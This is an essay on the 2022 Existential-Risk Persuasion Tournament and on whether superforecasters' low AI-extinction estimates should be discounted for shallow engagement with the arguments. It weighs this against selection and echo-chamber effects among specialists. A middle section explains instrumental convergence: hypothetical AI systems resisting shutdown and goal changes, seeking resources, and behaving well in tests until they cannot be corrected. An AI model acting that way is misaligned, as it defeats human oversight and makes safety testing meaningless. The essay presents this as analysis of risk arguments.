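# Does unequal engagement with the arguments justify discounting superforecasters' estimates of AI risk?

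## The tournament, the two groups and their estimates

Superforecasters are generalist forecasters who have proven accurate on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought 89 of them together with 80 specialists for a tournament on threats to human survival. The two groups were furthest apart on artificial intelligence. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

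Nobody can check either estimate for decades, so anyone who uses them has to decide how much to trust each group. A common objection to the lower estimate is that the superforecasters had not engaged enough with the case for worrying about AI. Much of that case concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A common reply is that people who spend years on these arguments are self-selected, and that long study may have made them more confident but not more accurate.

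### How forecasters earn the title

The word "superforecaster" comes from a set of tournaments that IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to find the best ways to get probability estimates from crowds. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. A typical question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together.

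These people did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if their success had been luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the paper that introduced the method, found that they kept up their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of 2016 would score 0.16 if he was and 0.36 if he was not. It takes scores on many questions to distinguish skill from luck.

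That requirement means that people can earn the title only on questions that are numerous and resolve soon. The tournament that Tetlock (2015) analysed in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covered 199 events over two years. *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), a white paper from Good Judgment, the project's commercial successor, covers 108 questions on elections, economic policy, COVID-19 and similar matters, which stayed open for 214 days on average. A question asked in 2022 about 2100 has a horizon of 78 years.

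The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 0.38% scores about 0.00001 and one who gave it 3% scores 0.0009, a difference that a single ordinary question can outweigh. A good record on elections and wars is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell a 1 in 260 risk from a 1 in 33 risk. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, conceded something similar in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), saying that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

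### How the tournament worked

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, and the two groups were expected to converge on good estimates.

FRI chose its experts from people who applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The experts worked on several risks, including nuclear war, biological threats and AI, and about 30 of the 80 answered the AI questions as AI specialists. FRI cautioned that those who signed up do not represent their fields. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post on the AI results that Hadshar wrote with FRI swaps these two numbers, but its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering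 the AI questions, more than the 80 it gives as their total.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the XPT for its own estimates of biological risk, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then placed superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later it merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated the questions again before each submitted a new forecast. Participants never had to agree, and the medians summarise their individual forecasts.

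Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing its members' arguments. In support of low estimates, Hadshar reports, teams stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to go to the effort of hunting them down. Some added that earlier predictions of human-level AI had not come true. In support of high estimates, teams argued that an AI system might improve itself until people could no longer control it, might act first to prevent its own shutdown, or might use up resources on which humans depend. Teams therefore raised the alignment arguments during the tournament, at least in outline, but this does not show how many participants worked through them.

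FRI paid participants for accurate forecasts on questions that would soon resolve, for rationales that persuaded other people, and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say. It added the third payment because accuracy prizes don't work for long-range questions. A prize awarded in 2100 would not motivate someone answering in 2022, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) proposed supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict one another's judgments.

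In the XPT, reciprocal scoring applied to questions about years after 2030. Suppose a participant believes that the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is 5%. She enters that as her own forecast, then predicts what the superforecasters and the experts will say, perhaps 0.5% and 4%. Her score depends on how close those two predictions are, and her own forecast doesn't directly affect it. The hope is that thinking hard about a question is a good way to predict what other careful people will conclude.

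It is unknown whether people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate about the distant future. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but notes that this may not hold for longer-range ones. Participants with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the experts' figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters also beat experts at reciprocal scoring overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which could explain their advantage without any superior insight into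 AI.

### What the two groups estimated

XPT participants estimated the probability of extinction, defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Both are narrower than "existential catastrophe", which in FRI's later work also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Hadshar published the medians below with FRI in 2023.

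| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 are about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and between five and six times for catastrophe. The ratio is far larger for nearer dates, at 200 to 1 for extinction by 2030. But the difference in percentage points is smaller for nearer dates, because both groups thought extinction by 2030 extremely unlikely.

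Superforecasters took AI risk more seriously than the gap between the two groups' estimates suggests. They rated extinction from AI by 2100 about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, which they put at 0.074%, and they put the total risk of extinction from all causes at 1%. When asked how they would divide extra money or researchers among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a survey after the tournament, in which superforecasters divided a hypothetical $50 billion from scratch and gave nuclear risk the largest share.

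Other figures also circulate, some of them for different questions. The AI estimates are most often confused with those for extinction from any cause, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave as 6% for all domain experts and 1% for superforecasters. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% from memory as the AI figures, but they match the all-cause medians. Another set comes from a survey after the tournament. Among the participants who completed it, the median estimates for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts.

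Participants in the same survey also gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. The superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%. Doubt about whether such systems will arrive in time therefore explains part of the superforecasters' low estimate, but not the gap between the groups, because the experts' median was still six times as high under the same assumption.

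The decimal places in all these figures overstate their precision. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, reasoning that the experts mostly had considered views already and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Nobody had tested this on either group when the results came out.

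Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published account of the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite prizes for persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute had already noted in 2023 that few minds changed even among the most active participants. If the groups had converged, an outsider could have treated the final figure as the product of both kinds of knowledge. Instead, the XPT produced two figures, and a reason to prefer one has to come from elsewhere.

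### Three meanings of "engagement"

FRI itself considered poor engagement as an explanation and examined it in a 2023 follow-up study. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the hypothesis combined several complaints: the participants were of low quality, the groups did not understand each other's arguments, and the exercise lacked energy. These complaints are distinct, but evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

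Prior exposure is how much someone had read and thought about AI risk before being asked for a forecast. Expertise in AI does not guarantee it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. An accomplished engineer may never have come across the argument that an AI system would resist being switched off. Superforecasters can also have prior exposure, since even one with no technical training may have followed the debate for years.

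Task effort is the time and care that someone put into forecasting and discussion during the study. It can be high when prior exposure is low. One XPT participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast related to pandemics, and said that reading up takes a newcomer to a field a long time. Someone who had settled on an answer years earlier could have entered a number in a minute, so counting hours spent in the tournament would make the newcomer look more engaged.

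Depth of understanding is how well someone grasps the arguments. It is the hardest of the three to measure, and hours spent on the arguments are a poor substitute, since someone can grasp an argument at once or still misunderstand it after a decade of reading. The XPT's closest thing to a test of understanding was reciprocal scoring, on which superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did. That suggests they knew roughly where the experts stood, but it is weak evidence that they could have explained why, because a person can guess that AI specialists will answer 3% without being able to give any argument for that figure.

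Discounting a group's estimate means giving it less weight than the group's forecasting record alone would warrant. The dispute is over whether a shortfall in exposure, effort or understanding justifies discounting the superforecasters' 0.38%. A shortfall matters only if it made their answers less accurate. Lower accuracy alone is a reason to have less confidence in the number, but moving towards the experts' 3% requires the further premise that the missing engagement lowered the superforecasters' estimate.

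## Why critics discount superforecasters' estimates for lack of engagement

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published *The Extinction Tournament* in July 2023, the month FRI released the XPT results. His own estimate of the risk of AI extinction was about 33%, far above the median of either group. He doubted the participants' grasp of the subject, suggesting that many of them "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a smart person to take the topic in. He added that this could also apply to some of the AI specialists, if their work was something like building robot arms. He didn't think that bad incentives explained the low numbers or that the participants were stupid, since both groups gave sensible answers wherever there was plenty of past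 data.

This was a guess, since Alexander had no measure of what anyone had read. He still gave the results some weight, calling the disagreement real and lowering his own estimate to 20–25%. He wrote that an account by Peter McCluskey, who had taken part in the XPT as a superforecaster, did most to stop him going lower. The two criticisms are therefore not fully independent, and only McCluskey's rests on first-hand experience.

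### What McCluskey saw

McCluskey (2023) reports in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that many of the superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One participant thought it a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey considered this his main success, but suspected that the participant had similar doubts and never got around to describing them.

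McCluskey put some of the blame on the tournament's format. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to cover more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few points that drive the disagreement, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also blamed himself, because he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype, and he arrived unprepared to argue the point.

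McCluskey's complaint also covers the experts. He noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He wrote that perhaps most of the changes in people's forecasts were "the blind leading the blind". He saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so his impression may not be representative. If he was right, though, his account is a reason to trust both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% less and to look for other evidence, not to prefer the experts' figure. McCluskey put more weight on the changing views of leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

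Convincing the superforecasters that AI was not overhyped would also have closed only part of the gap, since their median estimate was still only 1% even assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070.

### The argument in four steps

Other writers have made the complaint more bluntly. Michael Dickens, in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, wrote that McCluskey's experience matched his own assumption that people with very low estimates "just don't understand" the alignment problem, though he acknowledged that this assumption might be biased. A contributor to *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justified?* expected that the superforecasters had been unable to examine the detailed arguments and "would update after learning more".

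Put together, these complaints make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superforecasters engaged less with the case for AI risk than the people who give high estimates.
2. The arguments are long and unfamiliar, so anyone who looks at them briefly will misjudge them.
3. Fuller engagement would have raised the superforecasters' estimates.
4. Their low number therefore deserves less weight than their forecasting record alone would earn.

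Eli Lifland, a founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, openly considers how much time people have spent on AI risk when deciding whose estimates to defer to. When Samotsvety (2022) published its own forecasts of AI risk, he added a ranking. He put individuals with great judgment who had spent "a ton of time" on forecasting AI risk first, then his own group, then superforecasters as a body. He placed AI experts with good judgment who hadn't spent much time on the question fourth, although he was unsure about that placing. His ranking discounts superforecasters for lack of exposure, but it discounts many AI experts more heavily for the same reason.

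### Instrumental convergence, and where readers stop

A brief look at an alignment argument can mislead. One example is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

Suppose a shipping company builds a system to shorten its delivery times, and the system can make long plans and understands its own situation. It can't shorten delivery times if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop engineers from changing its goal, because a version with another goal would no longer work on delivery times. More money, computing power and influence would help it too. A system designed to cure a disease or prove theorems would have the same reasons, because survival, an unchanged goal and extra resources are useful for almost any purpose.

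The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on a machine feeling hatred or fear. An AI system could have reason to harm people because they might switch it off and because they use land and energy that it could use. Readers who don't know this part of the argument may ask why such a machine would harm anyone. Some XPT teams made a related point when they wrote that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down the last survivors. They may be right, since scattered survivors might pose no threat and hold little of value, but the system's lack of hatred wouldn't be enough to show it.

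If engineers retrain any system that misbehaves in tests, a system that understands this has a reason to behave well until nobody can correct it. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be poor evidence of safety. This step in the argument is easier to miss, and someone who stopped reading before it could reasonably assume that engineers would notice a dangerous system and fix it.

But a reader who stops too early can also come away too worried, thinking catastrophe is close to inevitable. That conclusion depends on further conditions. The system has to plan far ahead, care about more than finishing a limited task, and have a realistic chance of success. It has much less reason to resist if it expects to fail or if its goal includes accepting correction. Even if it has a reason to seek power, it may not be able to take power from everyone else.

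Anyone can follow each of these steps in a few minutes, but judging how much each one proves takes far longer. That is the best reason to think a brief look isn't enough.

### Why a shallow estimate need not be a low one

None of this shows that fuller engagement would have raised the superforecasters' estimates. Shallow work makes an estimate noisy, meaning it is likely to be far from the truth in either direction. The critics need to show that it also biased the estimates downward, so that they tend to be too low.

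Random errors in individual forecasts could hardly explain the eightfold gap between the two medians, because the group is so large. Suppose each superforecaster's answer was typically wrong by a factor of ten, with errors that were independent and as often too high as too low. Most of the errors would cancel, and the median of 88 such answers would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.4. So if the superforecasters' figure is far too low, they must have shared an error.

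Superforecasters may well have missed the same arguments, since they talk to one another, and averaging their estimates wouldn't correct for an argument none of them had met. But the direction of the error depends on which arguments they missed. Their estimates are probably too low if they missed the point about good behaviour in tests, but could be too high if they missed the conditions under which a system would have little reason to resist correction.

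The critics' best reason for expecting the estimates to be too low is that forecasters who don't know the arguments will fall back on history. No technology has yet caused human extinction, so their estimates start near zero and have far more room to rise than to fall. This makes it plausible that not knowing the arguments leads to low estimates, but it doesn't establish that the arguments are good enough to justify higher ones.

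In *Are very low P(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable?*, a contributor gave a different explanation for low estimates, arguing that forecasters score slightly better by ignoring rare disasters as long as none has happened. If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring each year, a decade will pass without one about 90% of the time. Throughout such a decade, someone who always answers 0% will outscore someone who correctly answers 1%. Tournaments could therefore favor superforecasters who underestimate rare disasters. But this bias has little to do with engagement, and reading more about alignment might not correct it.

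Lifland has suggested a third source, the way the question is framed. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report that divides the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises, all of which must hold for catastrophe to follow. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that this framing may push both Carlsmith and his readers towards estimates that are too low. For example, someone who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 26% risk of catastrophe. If she instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe, and gives each of those 80%, she arrives at a risk of 74%. This might explain low estimates among people who have worked through Carlsmith's report, but it can't support the claim that more reading raises estimates, since in this case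 reading would lower them.

Predicting which way someone else's mind would change is also logically difficult. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after reading more, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she expects more reading to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. An estimate of 0.4% is consistent with a 5% chance that the arguments would raise her estimate to 6% and a 95% chance that they would leave it at about 0.1%. A critic who has already read the arguments can claim to know that the first outcome is right, but that claim is only as reliable as the critic's judgment of the arguments, which the two sides dispute.

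### What would refute each premise

Evidence that the superforecasters had read as much as the people who gave high estimates, or could explain the arguments as well, would refute the claim that they engaged less. Most of the evidence from the XPT is what people remember, such as a comment under a post by Carlsmith in which a participant denied that most superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in any depth. McCluskey's knowledge of AI risk is a small piece of evidence against the claim.

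The claim that people misjudge the arguments after a brief look would be false if people who had studied them for a few weeks understood and weighed them as well as people who had studied them for years. McCluskey also provides a hint of this. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and he thought that discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. This is some evidence against Alexander's suggestion that there wasn't enough time, although people who know little about a subject can also run out of things to say.

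A more direct way to test whether fuller engagement would have raised the estimates is to give skilled forecasters the arguments and then ask for their estimates. Critics can point to the forecasting group Samotsvety, which discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Most of its members had read or at least skimmed the report. In 2022 the group put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, combining individual answers that ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.38% estimate for extinction. The group had recruited some members through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. The five forecasters who weren't highly engaged in that movement before joining had a combined estimate of 14%.

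In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that superforecasters who reviewed the same report put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, much lower than the 5% in his original report. They were more convinced than Carlsmith that alignment would be difficult, giving that premise, the one instrumental convergence does most to support, a 58% chance to his 40%. But they gave lower estimates than he did on all three of the later premises. The largest proportional difference was on whether AI systems that seek power would end up disempowering humanity, which they put at 5% and he had put at 40%. Nobody recorded these superforecasters' estimates before they read the report, so the exercise can't show whether reading it changed their estimates. FRI's 2023 collaboration did record estimates before and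 after.

McCluskey also noted that the superforecasters generally became more skeptical about AI risk during the persuasion stages of the XPT, moving away from the experts. He thought this counted in favour of skepticism, but didn't know how much.

The conclusion would fail if forecasters with little exposure to AI risk proved as accurate on AI questions as those with a lot. One commenter replied to the contributor who expected superforecasters to update that this reasoning "proves too much", because it implies that domain experts should consistently beat superforecasters, when the reverse is typical. Another answered that the evidence for superforecasters' superiority was sparse and looked more like parity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found parity overall, on 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.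 That result gives no reason to put extra weight on superforecasters' estimates on those questions, but there is also no sign that the experts' greater knowledge made them more accurate.

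## Why others distrust estimates that come from long engagement

Some people distrust high estimates from specialists who have spent years studying AI risk, although critics of the superforecasters treat those years as a reason for trust. People choose whether to study AI risk, and those who find the case weak rarely spend a decade on it. Those who stay work mostly with people who agree with them, and they write most of what a newcomer will read. The specialists' estimates could therefore be high even if the arguments were bad. On this view, the superforecasters' lack of prior exposure might be an advantage, because they were not selected for their views on AI.

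This position combines three mechanisms: selection, social reinforcement and unequal motivation.

### Who stays to study the argument

Most philosophers who specialize in religion believe in God, while most philosophers overall don't. The specialists' belief might reflect what they have learned, since they know the arguments for God's existence best, but believers are also more likely to choose the specialty. A commenter under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* used this comparison to object to a survey of researchers working on long-term AI questions at OpenAI and DeepMind.

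Selection can also happen partway through an argument. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) describes a version by the economist Philip Trammell, in which unconvinced readers drop out at random steps and only believers reach the end. If an argument has five steps and 30% of the remaining readers give up at each one, 168 of 1,000 readers will accept the whole argument. To them, every objector seems to have stopped at some elementary point, so they can always reply that the objector hasn't engaged with the rest, and they will feel secure whether or not the conclusion is true.

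But if most readers gave up on the argument at the same step, that would be a reason to doubt that step. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him most sharply about the step from power-seeking systems to the disempowerment of humanity.

Selection can raise a field's median estimate even if nobody learns anything after first reading the arguments. In an invented example, a thousand people read the case for AI risk, and each then estimates the chance of extinction. Their median is 1%, and about two-thirds answer between 0.2% and 5%. Only those who answer above 10% find the subject urgent enough to make a career of it. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of odds, 68 people join the field, and their median is 16%, sixteen times the median of everyone who read the case.

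In this calculation, the field's median would be 16% whether the true risk was 20% or one in a million. A stronger argument would presumably persuade more readers. If it raised the readers' median to 5%, with the same spread, 321 people would join instead of 68, but the field's median would rise only to 21%. The number of people who join is therefore much better evidence about the argument than what they believe after joining. To use that number, though, an outsider would also have to know how many people read the argument and did not join.

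Selection into the XPT's expert group was clearly less strict than this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 0.25% or lower, which is below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. But milder selection could still produce the gap between the two medians. Suppose the readers' median is also 0.38%, the spread is the same as before, and people with higher estimates are more likely to enter the field. The entrants' median reaches the experts' 3% if a person whose odds are ten times another's is about six times as likely to enter. Selection that strong is plausible for people who work on AI safety, but less so for people who study AI for other reasons.

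However, this milder version produces too few low answers. Only about 6% of the imaginary entrants would answer 0.25% or less, while a quarter of the real experts did. The XPT's AI experts were probably a mix of people who entered the field because of the arguments and people who entered it for other reasons.

### Years among people who agree

Social reinforcement can change people's minds after they join a community. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that many researchers go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and then work among people who all repeat that belief. They describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber where people now signal commitment by giving a high probability of doom. They offer no measurements, so this is a hypothesis.

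Agreement among colleagues is easy to overcount. Suppose a colleague who worked through the arguments independently is twice as likely to agree with a claim if it is true as if it is false. Agreement from ten such colleagues would multiply the odds in the claim's favor by 1,024. If all ten took their view from the same book, their agreement should only double the odds. Someone who has spent years in the field may no longer remember which of her colleagues reached their views independently.

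There is some evidence that peers influence people's estimates of AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on FRI's 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked skeptics and concerned participants which future events would most change their estimates. For both groups, one of the most informative was whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information. Either explanation would apply to the skeptics as well as the concerned participants.

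Narayanan and Kapoor apply the selection argument to forecasters too. They suspect that forecasters' estimates are also too high, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and worry about AI might lead someone to take up forecasting. This argument is less convincing for superforecasters than for forecasters in general, because an interest in AI risk isn't enough to earn the title.

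In most kinds of forecasting, results would expose a shared bias. Narayanan and Kapoor note that if a community of election forecasters always favored incumbents, a few elections would make it obvious. To show that results can't expose bias this way for very small risks, they imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster will have the better Brier score. If they answer the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000, still far more than anyone answers in a tournament.

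### Why the case for AI risk is longer than the case against

People who believe that AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to write about it, answer objections and raise money so that others can do the same, while people who find the case weak usually go back to other things. On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a self-described critic of AI-risk arguments compared the resulting imbalance to a man who hears out two missionaries, waits for atheists to knock on his door with the opposing case, and counts it in the missionaries' favor when none come.

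The imbalance can be large even when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose 100 people have looked into a question and half are convinced. If half the believers write an essay but only one of the 50 doubters does, a diligent reader will find 25 essays on one side and one on the other. She could read them all and still have a poor idea of how informed opinion is divided.

The critic thought the quality of the writing would be lopsided too, because no one has a professional reason to write against AI risk, and those who do so anyway often dislike its proponents or enjoy mocking them. A reader who looks for the other side finds hostile or careless pieces and concludes that there are no good objections. Another forum member doubted this explanation and argued that careful work on either side comes from people who care about the truth. He added that early advocates of work on existential risk often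 lost money and status as a result.

Unequal motivation doesn't show which side is right. The people who warned that CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone layer were right, and they cared more about the issue than those who saw no problem. Motivation can also become more equal once a cause threatens someone's income. Fossil fuel companies had reason to pay for arguments against climate science, and climate denial became well funded despite being wrong.

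One remedy is to imagine how strong the neglected side's case would be if it had as many full-time advocates. Another is to pay people with no stake in the question to examine it. The critic cited FRI's work with superforecasters as an example of the second, and this may be the best argument for taking their estimates seriously. FRI paid them to consider a question that most would otherwise have had little reason to study. But hiring neutral readers doesn't make the literature less lopsided, and it helps only if they examine the case properly, which their critics doubt.

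### Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

Scott Alexander thought the superforecasters had seen too little of the case for AI risk, but he has also defended people who refuse to be argued into a belief. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky's account seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as persuasive but could not all be true. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

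Alexander's reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds of a claim:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance that it would sound convincing if the claim were true ÷ chance that it would sound convincing if the claim were false)

Suppose someone gives a claim a 1% chance and then hears a convincing argument for it. If arguments for true claims of this kind convince her 90% of the time and arguments for false ones 30% of the time, she should raise her estimate to about 3%. If both kinds convince her 90% of the time, she should stay at 1%.

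By this reasoning, a superforecaster who can't find the flaw in the case for AI risk may still answer 0.4% because she has learned that clever arguments about unfamiliar subjects often convince her even when they are wrong, not because she is stubborn or lazy. A critic would then be mistaken to conclude that she hasn't engaged with the arguments just because she can't answer all of them.

But the rule helps only someone who already has a sensible starting estimate. Alexander could take his from archaeologists, who agreed that Velikovsky was wrong. On AI risk, specialists disagree widely, and their median estimate is well above the superforecasters'. Alexander also limits the rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he concedes that only people who don't follow it can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. If everyone followed it, nobody would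 take a new danger seriously on theoretical grounds alone.

### When good forecasters remain unpersuaded

A superforecaster who had worked on the XPT (another commenter calls him David) took the argument further in a comment on Rosenberg and colleagues' announcement of the 2023 results. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so each one must be very good to overcome that presumption. If careful people with good forecasting records spend many hours on an argument and come away with a very different view of its strength, he reasoned, it probably isn't good enough. He made an exception for arguments that depend on technical knowledge the forecasters lack.

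David objected to confidence in risk estimates much higher than the superforecasters' figure of about 1 in 1,000, though he thought the case for that figure was itself not very strong. He also thought the two sides faced unequal temptations, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

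Another commenter suggested that the concerned side relies on long arguments only because it predicts a break with the past and has to explain why that would happen. David thought this was probably true but didn't help the concerned side, because a position that is hard to argue for is usually less likely to be correct.

The strongest objection was that FRI had picked the skeptics for the 2023 collaboration because their estimates were low, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a sound argument would raise the estimates of a random group of good forecasters 60% of the time, and an unsound one 20% of the time. If the estimates don't rise, the odds that the argument is sound should halve. Now suppose the forecasters are chosen for their skepticism, and the two figures are 15% and 5%. If their estimates don't rise, the odds should fall by only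 about a tenth, because that result was likely whether or not the argument was sound.

David accepted the objection but pointed to the XPT. FRI hadn't chosen the XPT's superforecasters for their skepticism, and they didn't raise their estimates after hearing more arguments either. The two studies have different weaknesses, since the XPT's participants may not have engaged enough and the 2023 skeptics were unrepresentative. Together they are better evidence than either alone, but they don't rule out that a representative group would have changed its estimates if given enough time.

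One of the two domain experts among the 2023 skeptics also thought their lack of movement was informative, because they could have started low and then gone up by a few points as they found flaws in their early thinking. David's exception still leaves room for disagreement, because people who give high estimates may think that judging the arguments does require technical knowledge.

### Replies on behalf of the specialists

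Selection operates in every field, including reliable ones. People who study asteroid impacts presumably find the danger more interesting than most people do, and nobody dismisses their estimates for that reason. But astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, so they can show when an estimate is far too high. No comparable data exist for AI extinction. The asteroid example therefore shows that selection alone doesn't make a field untrustworthy, but selection could still be dangerous where observations can't correct it.

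Selection may also have affected the superforecasters. Some who came to think the risk was high might have left general forecasting to work on AI safety, so those who remain would be the unconvinced. This surely happens, but it would have to be common to matter much, because selection can greatly distort a small field while barely changing the large population it draws from. In the invented example, removing the 68 of 1,000 people who answered above 10% lowers the median only from 1% to about 0.9%.

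The final reply is that an argument's origin doesn't refute it. If an AI system has reason to avoid being switched off, it has that reason no matter who noticed it or how worried they are. Selection and reinforcement weaken only the inference from "the people who studied this longest are worried" to "there is probably something to worry about". Someone who has checked the arguments herself doesn't need that inference. Whether she should also doubt her own checking is a question in the philosophy of debunking.

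### Following the same people over time

Comparing people who have studied AI risk with people who haven't can't show whether studying it changed their views or their views influenced whether they studied it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who were least concerned also knew the least about safety concepts. Learning the concepts may have made people worried, or people who weren't worried may never have bothered to learn them.

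Recording the same people's estimates before and after they study the arguments removes much of this ambiguity. Suppose the thousand readers in the invented example had a median of 0.2% before they read the case and 1% afterwards. Who later joined the field can't explain that fivefold rise, because the same thousand people gave both sets of answers. The researchers would have to keep track of everyone, though, because if the unconvinced stopped replying, the remaining answers would overrepresent people who found the arguments convincing.

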